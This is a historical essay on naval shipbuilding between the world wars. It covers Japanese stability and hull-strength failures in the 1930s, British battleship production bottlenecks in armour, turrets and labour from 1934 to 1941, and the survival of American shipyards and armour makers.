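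Builders normally weighed materials and equipment as they went into a ship, but the Maizuru yard did not check the weight of the first boat, *Chidori*, until after her launch. She was 30 tons heavier than planned, in a boat of little more than 500 tons, and her centre of gravity was 30 centimetres too high. The yard reported that she lacked stability, and headquarters decided to wait for her trials.

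During trials in autumn 1933, *Chidori* rolled more than 30 degrees in a moderate turn at 28 knots, and the crew abandoned a sharper turn. The navy added bulges to the ship's sides. The ship then completed the sharper turn with a 20-degree roll, performed well enough in rough weather and entered service.

Her sister *Tomozuru* entered service on 24 February 1934. In the early hours of 12 March she was exercising near Sasebo when the weather worsened. The commander called off the exercise at 3.25 a.m., and her signal light disappeared at 4.12. Searchers found her upside down that afternoon. Rescuers saved 13 of the crew, but 100 men died, including the captain.

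A ship that leans over normally recovers because more of her hull enters the water on the low side and pushes her upright. This effect is weaker and disappears sooner if her centre of gravity is high. *Tomozuru*'s was raised because she had little fuel or water low in the hull and a full load of torpedoes above. Kobayashi puts the limit of her stability at less than 50 degrees. The waves were also arriving at nearly the same rhythm as her natural roll, which made each roll larger.

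The navy reviewed the stability of its whole fleet and modified ships in 1934 and 1935. The rebuilt torpedo boats had two torpedo tubes instead of four, slightly smaller guns in lighter mountings, and a top speed of 28 knots. The navy cancelled the other sixteen boats of the class and ordered a revised design.

### The storm damage to the Fourth Fleet

The second failure concerned strength. On 26 September 1935 the Fourth Fleet met a typhoon during exercises about 250 miles off north-eastern Japan, and more than fifty men died. The waves tore the bows off the Fubuki-class destroyers *Hatsuyuki* and *Yugiri* and damaged many other ships, including the carriers *Ryujo* and *Hosho*.

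According to Kobayashi's *The 4th Fleet incident*, the plating of each destroyer's forward deck buckled into wrinkles as the ship pitched over the waves. Repeated bending turned the wrinkles into cracks, and the bows broke off. The ships had served for up to seven years without such an accident, although some had shown signs of weakness.

An officer at Yokosuka had warned the navy this time too. That July he had examined similar wrinkles in another destroyer, *Murakumo*, concluded that the class was seriously weak, and advised the navy to reconsider sending these ships to the exercise. His superior rejected the advice for fear of embarrassing the authorities, and the navy strengthened only *Murakumo*.

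The investigators found that many of the navy's newer ships needed strengthening. Many welded hulls were weaker than their designers expected, so the yards went back to rivets for the most important joints, although welding had not caused the breaks. Workers stripped most of the plating and decks from small ships and lifted off their bridges, supporting them on logs while they reinforced the hulls. They finished most of the work by the end of 1936 and the rest by the end of 1938. The modifications left a Fubuki-class destroyer about 300 tons heavier than when she was new.

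### Lost skill or excessive demands

Lost practice during the battleship halt could hardly have caused these failures. Japan had built destroyers continuously, including 24 of the Fubuki class between 1926 and 1933. Its engineers also found both problems before the accidents. They measured *Chidori*'s centre of gravity and recognised that *Murakumo* was weak, but their superiors did not act fully on the results.

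Kobayashi blames both the officers who demanded so many weapons and the shipbuilders who agreed. Fujimoto's department was probably less willing to refuse than Hiraga's had been. After the accidents Hiraga, by then a university professor, helped Keiji Fukuda lead the redesign. The small carrier *Ryujo* had a similar history. During her construction the navy doubled her planned number of aircraft and added a second hangar on top of the first (Old Tokyo's *I.J.N. Light Aircraft Carrier Ryujo, c. 1935*).

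Designers had also underestimated the largest waves, and the yards used welding before they understood it well. But these mistakes came from trying new things, not from losing old skills. U.S. Naval Institute (1951) calls the interwar years a golden age of Japanese warship building. That is too generous to the ships of the early 1930s, though it is right that the yards stayed busy.

The treaties limited Japan to fewer ships than its rivals, which encouraged the naval staff to demand even more weapons on each one, though the treaties did not require this. Some American ships were unstable too. In December 1944 the destroyers *Hull*, *Monaghan* and *Spence*, their fuel tanks nearly empty, capsized in a typhoon.

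Other navies could learn little from the Japanese accidents because Japan kept the details secret. In 1938 the newspaper article *Unfit for the Sea?* (Papers Past) repeated London rumours that Japanese designers had sacrificed seaworthiness for guns. It was right about the general problem but gave the wrong year for *Tomozuru*'s capsizing and the wrong number of Mogami-class cruisers, six instead of four.

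### Steam, welding and gunnery

Naval engineers could draw on advances in power stations, which used steam at ever higher pressures and temperatures to get more electricity from each ton of coal. Hotter, denser steam carries more usable energy, so a ship can go farther on the same fuel or carry smaller boilers. But it requires better steel for the pipes, boilers and turbine blades, and more accurate machining of the turbines.

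The US Navy adopted this technology first in destroyers. Rear Admiral Harold Bowen, who led its Bureau of Engineering from 1935 to 1939, pushed it through against strong opposition from senior officers, according to Time. By the late 1930s new American warships used steam at about 600 pounds per square inch and 850 degrees Fahrenheit. During the war the navy said its new turbines cut fuel use by up to 35 per cent and added as much as 1,000 miles to a ship's range (Time).

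Those were the navy's best figures, and historians have since questioned the story behind them. *Too Far on a Whim to Walk Back on a Hunch*, a dissertation, argues that accounts of a major American advantage rely almost entirely on Bowen's autobiography. *Adapting to Innovation* finds that after 1938 the navy paid too little attention to how hard the new turbines were to make, which caused a serious bottleneck in wartime destroyer production.

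British naval engineers were more cautious than the Americans. The Admiralty tried steam at 500 pounds per square inch in the destroyer *Acheron*, completed in 1931, but the machinery gave trouble. Most British destroyers continued to use about 300 pounds. The US Navy bought turbines from General Electric and Westinghouse, large suppliers of power stations, whereas many British shipyards built their own to Parsons designs. Parsons also made power-station turbines, so British engineers had access to the technology. The Americans had a stronger reason to want range, since they expected to fight across the Pacific with few bases. The battleship treaties cannot explain the difference between the two navies, because they bound both equally.

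Japan again did less well, if the US technical mission was right. The mission criticised Japanese boiler design and reported that Japanese ships had only half the power of American ships of similar tonnage. That cannot have been generally true, because the Mogami-class cruisers had 152,000 horsepower, more than their American equivalents. The mission's finding that Japan was years behind in welding is easier to believe, given the welding problems of 1935.

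Welding could make a hull lighter because builders no longer had to overlap the plates and rivet them together. If it saved 5 per cent of the hull's weight in the budget above, the designer would have 700 tons to use elsewhere. Merchant yards and makers of tanks and bridges also used welding, so the technique could develop without battleships.

Fire control and shells depended more on navies. *Nelson* and *Rodney* were the first ships to carry a new British calculating machine for aiming heavy guns, and its makers also received orders for cruisers. Navies developed controls for anti-aircraft guns too, but the path of a fast aircraft proved much harder to predict than that of a ship. Aircraft, which had both civilian and military buyers, improved fastest of all. A battleship designer in 1936 therefore had better engines to work with than in 1921, but also had to protect the ship against much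 heavier bombs.

### Did the limits encourage innovation?

Some naval officers saw a reason to innovate as soon as the treaty was in force. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1925) argued that the quality of equipment was the only thing the United States could improve without limit, because the treaty had fixed the number of major ships and American crews could at best equal those of other navies.

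In a 2009 U.S. Naval Institute interview, *Agents of Innovation*, the military historian John Kuehn rejects the view, which he attributes to the historian Samuel Eliot Morison, that the Washington Naval Treaty was uniformly bad for naval design. He puts most weight on Article XIX, which stopped the United States from strengthening its bases in the western Pacific. To fight Japan without those bases, the fleet needed long-range ships and a way to repair them far from home. Kuehn developed this argument in his 2008 book of the same name, about the U.S. Navy's General Board.

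Kuehn's three main examples are battleship modernisation, floating dry docks that could travel with the fleet, and the "flying-deck cruiser", a cruiser with a small flight deck. In his account, the Americans made better use of the limits than others did because the General Board brought together officers from different branches and in 1922 wrote a naval policy based explicitly on the treaty. The navy distributed this policy throughout the fleet.

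Pearlman (2010), reviewing Kuehn's *Agents of Innovation*, thinks Kuehn proves his case. He adds that the freeze released time and money for submarines and carriers, whereas the battleship had nearly reached its technical limit by 1918. The claim about battleships is doubtful, since *Warspite*'s new machinery alone shows that they could still improve a great deal.

The navy was working on mobile dry docks more than a year before the Washington conference, which makes them a weaker example of the treaty's influence. In March 1920 Commander D. C. Webb, a student at the Naval War College, proposed a self-propelled dock to support campaigns overseas, and the navy had a preliminary design by September, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. The treaty's ban on new fortifications gave officers a good reason to keep working on the idea, but the navy didn't build its great fleet of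 floating docks until the Second World War, as the Naval Historical Center's *Building the Navy's Bases in World War II* describes. It never built a flying-deck cruiser.

Britain and Japan worked under similar limits on ships, yet Kuehn thinks their navies innovated less well. If he is right, the General Board's way of working must explain much of the American success, and it might have produced good results without a treaty. Small budgets also forced officers to look for alternatives to a larger fleet. Kuehn allows for such other causes when he says the improvements came about within the treaty's limits and partly because of them.

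Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that arms control usually moves competition into whatever the agreement leaves uncontrolled, and can discourage decisions a country needs to make. *Tomozuru* fits the first part of his argument well, since Japan built her to exploit a treaty exemption. Japanese officers put a destroyer's guns on a 600-ton boat under the same pressure that led American officers to think about range.

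Even in the United States, the halt in battleship building did not ensure good work on other weapons. The Mark 14 torpedo, which American submarines carried into the Second World War, had serious faults. Kuehn said in *Agents of Innovation with John Kuehn* (Acquisition Talk, 2019) that the idea behind the torpedo was good but the testing was completely inadequate, even though the navy had the whole interwar period to test it.

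## Britain's return to battleship building, 1934–1941

By 1933 the British government knew which parts of a battleship its industry would struggle to make. After Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931, the Supply Board, a group of officers and officials who planned wartime production, began to examine armaments firms one by one. The Board worked in secret and had no budget, so it could only report shortages to more senior committees. Britain did little about the shortages until 1936. It began five battleships in 1937 and planned to finish them in 1940, but only one was ready by the end of that year.

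### The surveys of 1932–35

In October 1932 Rear-Admiral Charles Forbes, the Controller of the Navy, told the Board that gun mountings had always been a nightmare for the Admiralty and held up every kind of warship. The Board's shipbuilding committee wanted almost all of the Vickers-Armstrong works at Elswick, on the Tyne, to make mountings. The army wanted the same works for armoured vehicles, and the Air Ministry for aircraft. According to *Planning and Profits*, officials visited the company late that year, divided its Elswick and Barrow factories among the three services, and gave the navy first claim on the mounting plant.

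In March 1933 the Admiralty estimated that in a war it would depend on private firms for 95 per cent of its hulls, 98 per cent of its engines, 70 per cent of its guns and all of its armour and mountings. According to another paper from that month, a shortage of men who could design and make mountings had delayed the guns for *Nelson* and *Rodney*, and firms had brought back pensioners to teach younger workers. Those ships came only a few years after *Hood*, so some of the skill had been lost before the long gap in orders began.

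Officials were slower to study labour. In 1929 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated defence planning, had told the Board to consider only raw materials, to keep the problem simple. The Board returned to labour in 1934, and that November it warned that the shortage of skilled workers, especially in shipbuilding and armaments, was likely to prove "a major limiting factor" in expanding production. The Ministry of Labour joined the inquiry the same month. By April 1935 officials had listed dozens of shipbuilding trades, from angle smiths to welders, with the number of workers in each and the number they expected to need.

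The total fell far short of what the three services would need if they all expanded at once. Unemployment was still about 12 per cent, but unemployed labourers lacked the skills to cut gears for a turret, and many of the country's skilled engineers were working in car factories.

### Why the shortages lasted until 1936

The naval treaties explain part of the delay, since the Admiralty had little use for 14-inch or 16-inch turrets when it had no battleships to build. But the treaties still allowed the government to enlarge an armour works or pay a firm to train apprentices.

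Money was a greater obstacle. In early 1934 the Defence Requirements Committee, made up of the heads of the three services and senior civil servants, recommended an extra £21 million to correct the navy's deficiencies and about £67 million for new ships over five years. The Chancellor, Neville Chamberlain, persuaded ministers to cut the £21 million to £13 million and to decide on new ships one year at a time. Naval spending rose only from £53.4 million in 1933–34 to £64.9 million in 1935–36.

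Ministers also feared that voters would oppose rearmament. At a by-election in Fulham in October 1933, Labour overturned a government majority of more than 14,500 and won by nearly 5,000, and many politicians took the result as a vote against rearmament. Over the following two years, more than ten million people took part in the Peace Ballot, an unofficial poll in which over nine in ten supported international disarmament. The government committed itself to a large programme only after winning the general election of November 1935.

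The Cabinet also wanted to settle whether Germany or Japan was the main enemy before it spent much on industry. *Planning and Profits* criticises it for confusing two questions, and the criticism is persuasive for the navy, because a larger gun-mounting shop would have been useful against either country. In 1934 a panel of three industrialists advised the Board to place "educational orders", small contracts that would teach firms to make unfamiliar weapons. Few were placed before late 1935, and most of those were for aircraft engines and other equipment the navy did not need.

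The firms would not expand on their own, because they doubted that rearmament would last. Sir James Lithgow, a member of the panel, took control of Beardmore in early 1936. He expected the firm's new plant, costing more than £600,000, to have little commercial value by 1940, so he refused an interest-free loan and made the Treasury pay for it.

Some capacity nearly disappeared in the meantime. In 1935 Fairfield almost went bankrupt when a shipping line failed to pay it £133,000 for a liner. Lithgow bought the yard, which later built one of the five battleships. In 1934 his yard-closing company, National Shipbuilders Security, had bought a disused naval yard at Walker, on the Tyne, but kept it ready to reopen at six months' notice instead of clearing the site. *Planning and Profits* argues that Lithgow changed the company's policy because of what he had learned from the Supply Board, though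 the evidence is circumstantial.

### The White Paper and the five orders

In November 1935 the Defence Requirements Committee called for at least seven new battleships, fifteen cruisers and four aircraft carriers. It now thought that industry, rather than money or politics, might limit naval rearmament before 1940. The government's White Paper of March 1936 announced only the first year's work, including two battleships, five cruisers and a small carrier. It also said that financial safeguards must not delay production. Lord Weir, an engineering manufacturer on the panel who had become the government's most influential industrial adviser, had recommended this.

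The navy ordered the first two battleships of the King George V class in the summer of 1936, one from Vickers-Armstrong on the Tyne and the other from Cammell Laird at Birkenhead. Both firms laid their keels on 1 January 1937, the first day the treaties allowed. The Clyde builders were angry at being left out, and Lithgow warned Sir Thomas Inskip, the new Minister for Coordination of Defence, of "political agitation" on the Clyde if he did not correct the balance. John Brown and Fairfield, both on the Clyde, and Swan Hunter, on the Tyne, began the other three ships between May and July that year. The five ships together cost nearly £40 million.

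Each of the five ships went to a different yard, so the hulls could be built at the same time. But all five needed armour from the same three companies and turrets from a single company.

The Admiralty also had to choose the guns before it knew what other navies would do. The Second London Naval Treaty of March 1936 set a limit of 14 inches, which would rise to 16 if any signatory of the Washington treaty refused to comply. Japan refused, but by then the British had designed their ships around 14-inch guns, and starting again would have delayed the turrets even further.

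### Armour

In 1934 the Admiralty revived its premium on armour orders, and in return the three remaining makers promised to keep enough plant to produce up to a combined 18,000 tons a year. A ship of the King George V class carried roughly 12,500 tons of armour, so five needed about 62,500 tons. At 18,000 tons a year, this would have occupied the whole industry for almost three and a half years, leaving no capacity for cruisers or for the new aircraft carriers, which had armoured flight decks.

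In the summer of 1936 the Admiralty asked Beardmore to double its capacity to 9,000 tons a year. On those figures, the industry's total would have risen to 22,500 tons, but the armour for the five battleships would still have taken nearly three years. The Treasury also paid to expand Firth-Brown's Atlas Works in Sheffield. Some of the companies were still installing equipment in 1938, a year after the keels were laid.

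*After ‘The Arsenal of the World’* describes how the Sheffield companies struggled to meet demand from 1936 while also expanding into steel parts for tanks and aircraft.

In the spring of 1936 a committee of ministers thought it "very bad policy" to buy finished munitions abroad. Two years later the Admiralty ordered more than 10,000 tons of armour from the Vítkovice steelworks in Czechoslovakia, much of it for the new carriers. The order was more than half the annual capacity that the three British makers had promised. By 1938 the yards were warning that they did not have enough plate to finish their ships, and the Admiralty sent them instructions for storing incomplete vessels until the parts arrived.

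### Guns and gun mountings

In March 1937 Weir calculated that the navy would need at least 450 guns and mountings by 1940, for old ships as well as new ones. Only Vickers-Armstrong, Beardmore and the state arsenal at Woolwich could make heavy guns, and a large gun took at least a year to make. Beardmore received a quarter of the combined order for naval and anti-aircraft guns. In September ministers learned that Beardmore's delays would set the programme back by at least six months. By then Lithgow was spending £2 million on the works and was there five days a week. In 1938 the company expanded its capacity to make gun forgings, the rough steel pieces from which barrels are made.

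The mountings were a worse problem. Each of the five battleships had two four-gun turrets and one two-gun turret, so the class needed fifteen heavy turrets. It also needed forty smaller turrets for its 5.25-inch guns, of the same type used by the new Dido-class cruisers. Vickers-Armstrong had to make the heavy turrets while also supplying the other services. *The Structure of Munitions Industry*, part of the British official history of the war, notes that the company contributed heavily to almost every branch of war production, including ships, tanks, aircraft, guns and small arms.

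In 1937 Reginald Henderson, Controller of the Navy, worked out a compromise with Harold Brown, a naval engineer who had moved to the War Office to run its munitions production. Vickers-Armstrong would use one site only for tanks, and the Admiralty could use the rest. They settled this privately with Charles Craven, the company's managing director, because Brown had lost patience with the official committees. An informal group known as the Boilermakers grew out of such talks and continued to divide up factories over lunch in a hotel restaurant.

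The deal could not create new turret shops. In October 1937 Henderson told the Supply Board that for the next three years the navy could not complete its planned ships with all their guns, however many slipways it had. The Admiralty also wanted seven twin turrets on each Fiji-class cruiser but settled for four triples because there were not enough mountings even for the Didos.

### How one late part delays a whole class

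A simple example shows why the last ships of a class are delayed most. Suppose that five hulls are all ready for their turrets 30 months after work begins. Each needs three turrets, and one factory makes all fifteen. It delivers the first after 26 months and another every two months, completing one ship's set before starting the next. The times are invented, but the numbers of ships and turrets are real.

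| Ship | Hull ready (month) | Third turret arrives, one every 2 months | One every 2½ months | Two factories, one a month in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 | 31 | 28 |
| Second | 30 | 36 | 38½ | 31 |
| Third | 30 | 42 | 46 | 34 |
| Fourth | 30 | 48 | 53½ | 37 |
| Fifth | 30 | 54 | 61 | 40 |

The first ship does not wait for its turrets, but the fifth waits two years. If each turret takes an extra two weeks, the first ship is a month late and the fifth is delayed another seven months. Building the hulls faster makes no difference, but a second turret factory would cut the fifth ship's wait from 24 months to 10.

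Late drawings have a different effect. If the factory starts three months late, every ship is three months late.

The Admiralty could soften these delays by moving a turret from one ship to another or by slowing work on a hull that would have to wait for its turrets anyway, but neither would have produced more turrets. Supply officials therefore worried more about one factory at Elswick than about the yards. About 100 berths suitable for warships or liners had survived into 1935, with room for three-quarters of a million tons of shipping, while private yards had built barely 80,000 tons of warships between 1933 and 1935.

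### Draughtsmen and skilled trades

A mounting shop could do little until draughtsmen had drawn thousands of parts. In 1936 the Admiralty added to their work on the King George V class by reducing one turret in each ship from four guns to two, to save weight for armour. Vickers-Armstrong therefore had to design two kinds of 14-inch turret, as well as the new 5.25-inch mounting. Under the 1937 deal the company also lent much of its design department to Brown and Henderson, partly for work on tanks.

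Every way employers had to find more fitters and riveters was slow or unpopular. Apprentices took about five years to train. Firms could split skilled jobs into simpler tasks for less skilled workers, which was called dilution, but the trade unions disliked it. Weir and the Supply Board did not want to provoke the unions before an emergency. The Defence Requirements Committee estimated in 1935 that the three services would need about 120,000 more skilled or semi-skilled workers. In May 1936 Weir was still explaining to ministers that the country had no effective reserve of trained men.

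The government made the shortage worse by insisting that rearmament should not disrupt ordinary business. World trade had recovered, and the warship yards took merchant orders as well as naval ones. Some were soon working at full capacity, while purely merchant yards had too little work to justify training more apprentices.

In July 1937 a new committee of shipbuilders and officials found plenty of empty berths but not enough men to use them, so it advised against reopening the yards that Lithgow's company had closed. It calculated that if the government decided where each order went, merchant yards could build 932,000 tons beyond the naval programme, leaving the warship yards free for warships. An estimate that November put the number of skilled workers needed for shipbuilding and naval engineering at more than 400,000, in over 200 specialities.

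Ministers reserved the allocation plan for wartime. They did not ask industry to put defence work first until March 1938, and even then they did not compel it. By then wages and prices in the warship yards had perhaps risen by 15 to 20 per cent. *Planning and Profits* finds that profits on naval contracts rose much faster, to more than 30 per cent, because the Warshipbuilders' Committee was still fixing prices. The committee's rota did not include battleships because they were so large and so few.

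### When the five ships were finished

The contracts required completion in 1940. By February 1938 the Admiralty had allowed almost six more months, so the programme was running late well before the war.

| Ship | Builder | Keel laid | Finished | Time from keel | Months after the end of 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *King George V* | Vickers-Armstrong, Tyne | January 1937 | December 1940 | 47 months | 0 |
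| *Prince of Wales* | Cammell Laird, Birkenhead | January 1937 | March 1941 | 51 months | 3 |
| *Duke of York* | John Brown, Clydebank | May 1937 | November 1941 | 54 months | 10 |
| *Anson* | Swan Hunter, Tyne | July 1937 | June 1942 | 59 months | 18 |
| *Howe* | Fairfield, Govan | June 1937 | August 1942 | 63 months | 20 |

The navy commissioned the first two ships in October 1940 and January 1941, before their builders had quite finished them. The last ship, *Howe*, entered service in August 1942. *Planning and Profits* gives the date as June 1942, but that was when *Anson* entered service.

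Late guns and mountings probably caused most of the delay to *King George V*, since she was well advanced before the war could interfere much. *Prince of Wales* was also waiting for guns and mountings when a German bomb exploded in the water beside her at Birkenhead in August 1940, buckling her plates and flooding several compartments. *Duke of York* was next in line for turrets, and by then the yards were also repairing damaged ships and building escorts.

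The war did more to delay the last two ships, *Anson* and *Howe*. The Admiralty held *Anson* back to fit radar and extra anti-aircraft guns, and diverted men and materials from *Howe* to merchant ships and escorts, which it needed more urgently against German submarines. The builders had laid all five keels within seven months but completed the ships over more than twenty months. The spacing looks like the queue in the example, but wartime decisions caused much of it for *Anson* and *Howe*.

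### *Lion* and *Vanguard*

The next class was to have nine 16-inch guns and displace about 40,000 tons. Cammell Laird laid down *Temeraire* in June 1939, and Vickers-Armstrong laid down *Lion* in July. The Admiralty suspended both in October, a month after the war began, and never finished them. They could not have been ready for battle before 1944, and building their new triple turrets would have taken up workshop capacity needed for everything else.

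*Vanguard* was an attempt to avoid the wait for new turrets. In 1939 the Admiralty still had the four twin 15-inch turrets from *Courageous* and *Glorious* in store, and its designers designed a fast new battleship to use them. The turrets dated from the First World War, but modernising them was much quicker than making new ones.

John Brown laid down *Vanguard* in October 1941 and finished her in 1946. Although her heavy turrets were already in stock, she took longer to build than *King George V* because the yard had more urgent work and too few men. If the Admiralty had begun her in 1937, when labour was less scarce, the old turrets might have saved a good deal of time.

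### The historians' dispute

In 1935 the Defence Requirements Committee gave an early version of the first explanation for these delays, blaming the loss of plant and skill on the lack of British and foreign orders since the Washington treaty. In *British Seapower and Procurement between the Wars* (1988), the naval historian G. A. H. Gordon reached a similar view of the effects of disarmament. The shortages fit this account well, because they were worst in the trades with almost no civilian customers.

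Building times fit less well with the explanation that the yards lost skills during the halt. *King George V* took 47 months, compared with about 56 for *Nelson* in the 1920s, so the yards had not become slower over the gap. They had been much faster before the First World War, when *Queen Elizabeth*, laid down in 1912, took little more than two years. Destroyers also fit the explanation poorly. British yards built them throughout the 1920s and 1930s, yet by 1938 a Tribal-class destroyer took as long to build as a battleship fifteen times her size had during the First World War. The yards still knew how to build destroyers, but they were short of guns and men because the navy had ordered so much at once.

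In *Planning and Profits*, Christopher Miller puts most of the blame on the Cabinet. The planners had identified the shortages of mountings, guns and armour by 1933 and of labour by 1934, but ministers did not pay for much new plant until the second half of 1936. Miller argues that modest spending in 1934 would have let the firms renew their equipment and train apprentices before the large orders came.

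The dates support this argument. *The Structure of Munitions Industry* records that new aircraft factories begun between 1936 and 1938 took little more than a year to build. If an armour or gun-mounting shop took about as long, one approved in late 1934 could have been working in 1936. An apprentice who started in 1934 would have qualified in 1939, when the battleships needed their turrets.

The Cabinet could not have saved all the lost time. The treaties fixed when the keels could be laid, and the Admiralty could not order turrets until it had settled on a gun. The historian Keith Neilson argues that industry, not finance, set the pace of naval building in the 1930s. Miller replies that the half-empty yards of 1934 could easily have absorbed the £21 million. Miller is right, but berths were never the main shortage. Money spent on turret and armour plant in 1934 would have helped more, especially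 with *Duke of York*, *Anson* and *Howe*. Saving even a few months might have let the builders finish more of the work on these ships before they lost men to the war.

David Edgerton argues in *Warfare State* (2005) that Britain was neither disarmed nor declining. He notes that British yards launched a million tons of naval ships between 1928 and 1941, more than any other country's, and that the navy had thoroughly rebuilt its older battleships. He also considers 1913 an unfair standard, because Britain was then in an arms race with Germany.

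Miller accepts that last point and compares the interwar years with the decade before the race. Private yards launched about 82,000 tons of warships a year in that decade, and averaged 20,000 to 28,000 tons a year in the interwar years before rearmament, depending on the figures used. Miller also objects that total tonnage does not show whether a country could make a particular turret or plate.

Edgerton is nevertheless right about Britain's relative strength. In 1937 Britain had five battleships under construction, along with carriers, cruisers and destroyers. Germany took about 50 months to commission *Bismarck*, slightly longer than Britain took to finish *King George V*. His argument is weaker for the trades that served only battleships. *After ‘The Arsenal of the World’* asks whether the "warfare state" favoured newer weapons over older ones, and the budgets suggest that it did. Between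 1934–35 and 1938–39, naval spending rose from £56.6 million to £132.4 million, while air force spending rose from £17.6 million to £143.5 million.

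## Shipyards in the United States, Japan, France and Italy, 1922–1941

No country had a civilian market for battleship armour and turrets, but governments differed in how much of this industry they owned and how much other naval work they ordered during the halt. The United States and Japan began no capital ships between 1921 and 1937. France and Italy could have begun new ones in 1927, but France waited until 1932 and Italy until 1934.

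### What Congress chose not to build

American yards got much less work than the treaties allowed. Between 1920 and 1932 they built 40 warships totalling 197,670 tons, less than half the tonnage of either Britain (472,318) or Japan (410,467), according to Stobo's *A Worker's History of the Brooklyn Navy Yard, 1925-1945* (2004). In the mid-1920s Congress authorised eight cruisers but at first paid for only two. The navy also had less need for new destroyers because it had built so many during the First World War.

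President Herbert Hoover delayed three more cruisers before the London conference, and during the Depression he suspended new construction for two years. *An Analysis of the Causal Factors Behind the United States Navy's Warship-Building Programs* (Barrett, 2005) finds that the government authorised no new warships during Hoover's four years in office. Representative Carl Vinson tried to pass bills to build the fleet up to the treaty limits in 1930 and 1932. The first failed because the London talks might have lowered the limits, and the second because Congress wanted to cut spending.

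Under the Washington tables, the United States could have begun five battleships between 1931 and 1933. Congress refused to pay for smaller ships and probably would not have paid for these either, so the London Treaty probably took little work from American yards at first. It mattered more from the summer of 1933, when the government began to spend heavily on warships and could otherwise have included battleships.

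### Which yards survived

Only six of the 54 American shipyards that opened to meet First World War demand stayed active between the wars, and half of the older yards closed or stopped building new ships. Carroll (2024), in *Ship Shaping*, takes these figures from the historian Thomas Heinrich. Most of the wartime yards had opened to build merchant ships quickly and would have closed even without a naval treaty.

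The most serious loss was William Cramp & Sons of Philadelphia, which had built battleships since the 1890s. It finished five light cruisers by 1925, found too little work to replace them, and gave up shipbuilding in 1927. The navy paid to reopen the yard in 1940, but its first submarines took about two years or more to build, roughly twice as long as those of established submarine builders. This suggests that a closed yard loses much of its ability even if the site survives. But Cramp had not specialised in submarines before it closed, and by 1941 it was competing for workers with every other yard on the Delaware River.

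Three large private yards survived: Newport News in Virginia, New York Shipbuilding at Camden in New Jersey, and Bethlehem Steel's Fore River yard in Massachusetts. The last two worked on the big carrier conversions until 1927. Newport News refitted the liner *Leviathan*, built passenger ships and cruisers, and made water turbines for hydroelectric dams.

New York Shipbuilding also depended on a mix of civilian and naval orders. According to *Between the Wars*, a history of the yard, it built six cruisers and the 24,000-ton liners *Manhattan* and *Washington*, whose geared turbines its own engineers designed. This work could keep a yard's platers, turbine designers and large slipways in use, but it didn't involve fitting battleship armour.

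The private yards got very little naval repair work, because the navy sent most repairs and modernisation to its own yards. Carroll puts the private yards' share at $1.87 million from 1920 to 1939.

The three big private builders also coordinated their bids for cruisers in 1928. A Senate investigation later found that naval officials had known about and encouraged this, because they cared more about keeping the yards in business than about getting the lowest price. The British destroyer rota had much the same purpose, though British shipbuilders seem to have hidden more of their scheme from the Admiralty.

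### The navy yards

The American government owned several yards that could build large warships. These could not go bankrupt, but they could run out of work. The Brooklyn yard, officially the New York Navy Yard, had 16,704 workers in December 1918 and 3,641 by August 1922. It then relied on repair work for four years until it started the cruiser *Pensacola* in 1926. *The New Deal Yard, 1933* describes it as having only two destroyers under construction before orders picked up again.

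Local politicians helped keep the navy yards open. The Navy Department thought it had too many yards on the east coast and considered those at Boston and Charleston, South Carolina, unnecessary, but both had powerful supporters in Congress. Charleston could build nothing larger than a destroyer, so the navy ordered a gunboat there, though the ship would be of little use in a Pacific war.

Carroll argues that spreading orders in this way raised the cost of each ship but won votes for a larger navy and preserved yards that the country later needed. Carroll is clearly right about the extra cost, since the navy knew about it at the time. The benefit of preserving yards probably varied, because keeping a destroyer yard busy did little to prepare the country to build battleships.

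### Public works money

In June 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt set aside $238 million of public works money for 32 warships. Barrett counts 30, probably because he leaves out gunboats. The chief constructor, Rear Admiral Emory Land, had warned that private yards were nearly starved of work. Land and his allies in Congress had worked to get ships included in the public works bills, and Vinson had pressed the idea on Roosevelt before Roosevelt took office.

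Harold Ickes, who ran the public works programme, thought warships were a poor way to relieve unemployment. Shipyards needed skilled workers and expensive plant, whereas a road scheme could quickly employ almost anyone. The shipbuilders' association, which had an obvious interest in a high figure, replied that $105 million of the $130 million going to private yards would be spent on labour. Building warships also kept skilled shipbuilders available to the navy.

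The Vinson-Trammell Act of March 1934 authorised enough ships to bring the navy up to its treaty limits by 1942, but Congress still had to provide the money each year. The act gave half the ships to government yards and limited private builders' profits to 10 per cent.

From July 1933 to June 1937 the navy spent about $584 million on replacing and expanding the fleet, according to budget figures that Carroll reproduces. Emergency funds supplied $270 million of this, including nearly three-quarters of the money spent in the year to June 1935. The yards therefore had about four years of growing naval work before they began a battleship.

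Heinrich's *Warship Builders* (2020) treats this period as the foundation of American wartime production. According to Bassoli's (2022) review, Heinrich rejects the idea that private firms simply converted to war work in the early 1940s. He finds that warship builders relied on skilled workers and flexible, small-batch production rather than the methods of car factories, and that federal spending in the 1930s had helped them gain the experience. Bailey, who also reviewed the book, calls it an excellent reference and a comparative history.

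Heinrich's argument is convincing for hulls and engines, which the yards built throughout the 1930s, but less so for thick armour, which nobody had ordered.

The recovery was also uneven. Merchant orders improved in 1935 and 1936, and private builders objected to new labour rules on government contracts. Some refused to bid for warships. A recession followed in 1937, and Roosevelt gave the first two new battleships to navy yards. New York Shipbuilding, with 5,300 workers, nearly shut down in 1938. Its employees, the local chamber of commerce and schoolchildren appealed for work, and the yard later received the order for the battleship *South Dakota*.

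The company was in crisis because it had failed to win several merchant contracts and had received no major warship order since 1933. The building holiday, which was already over, had little to do with it. The country nearly lost one of its few large private warship yards just as battleship building was starting again.

Congress raised the navy's authorised size by 20 per cent in May 1938, and after France fell in 1940 it approved another 1.3 million tons of warships. In June 1940 twelve private yards were building for the navy. A year later 108 had contracts, according to *Preparing For War, 1937-1941, Part 1*, a history of the Brooklyn yard.

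### American armour and the idle plant

None of America's three armour makers, Carnegie-Illinois, Bethlehem and Midvale, received a contract for battleship armour between 1922 and 1938. According to the chapter *Armor* in the navy's official history of its Bureau of Ordnance, Carnegie-Illinois's Homestead works had kept only one of the main people who knew how to make such armour, and the rest had left the industry.

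The loss of knowledge was probably not complete. From 1933 the navy had persuaded all three companies to make experimental plates between 5 and 18 inches thick. Many failed when the navy fired shells at them, so the companies did need practice. They changed the alloys and heat treatment, and learned more from two samples of German plate made by Krupp. The navy also got the companies to share their methods. Their armour had differed considerably in quality up to 1923, but NavWeaps' *US Armor Plate Types* says the differences were minor once production resumed in the mid-1930s.

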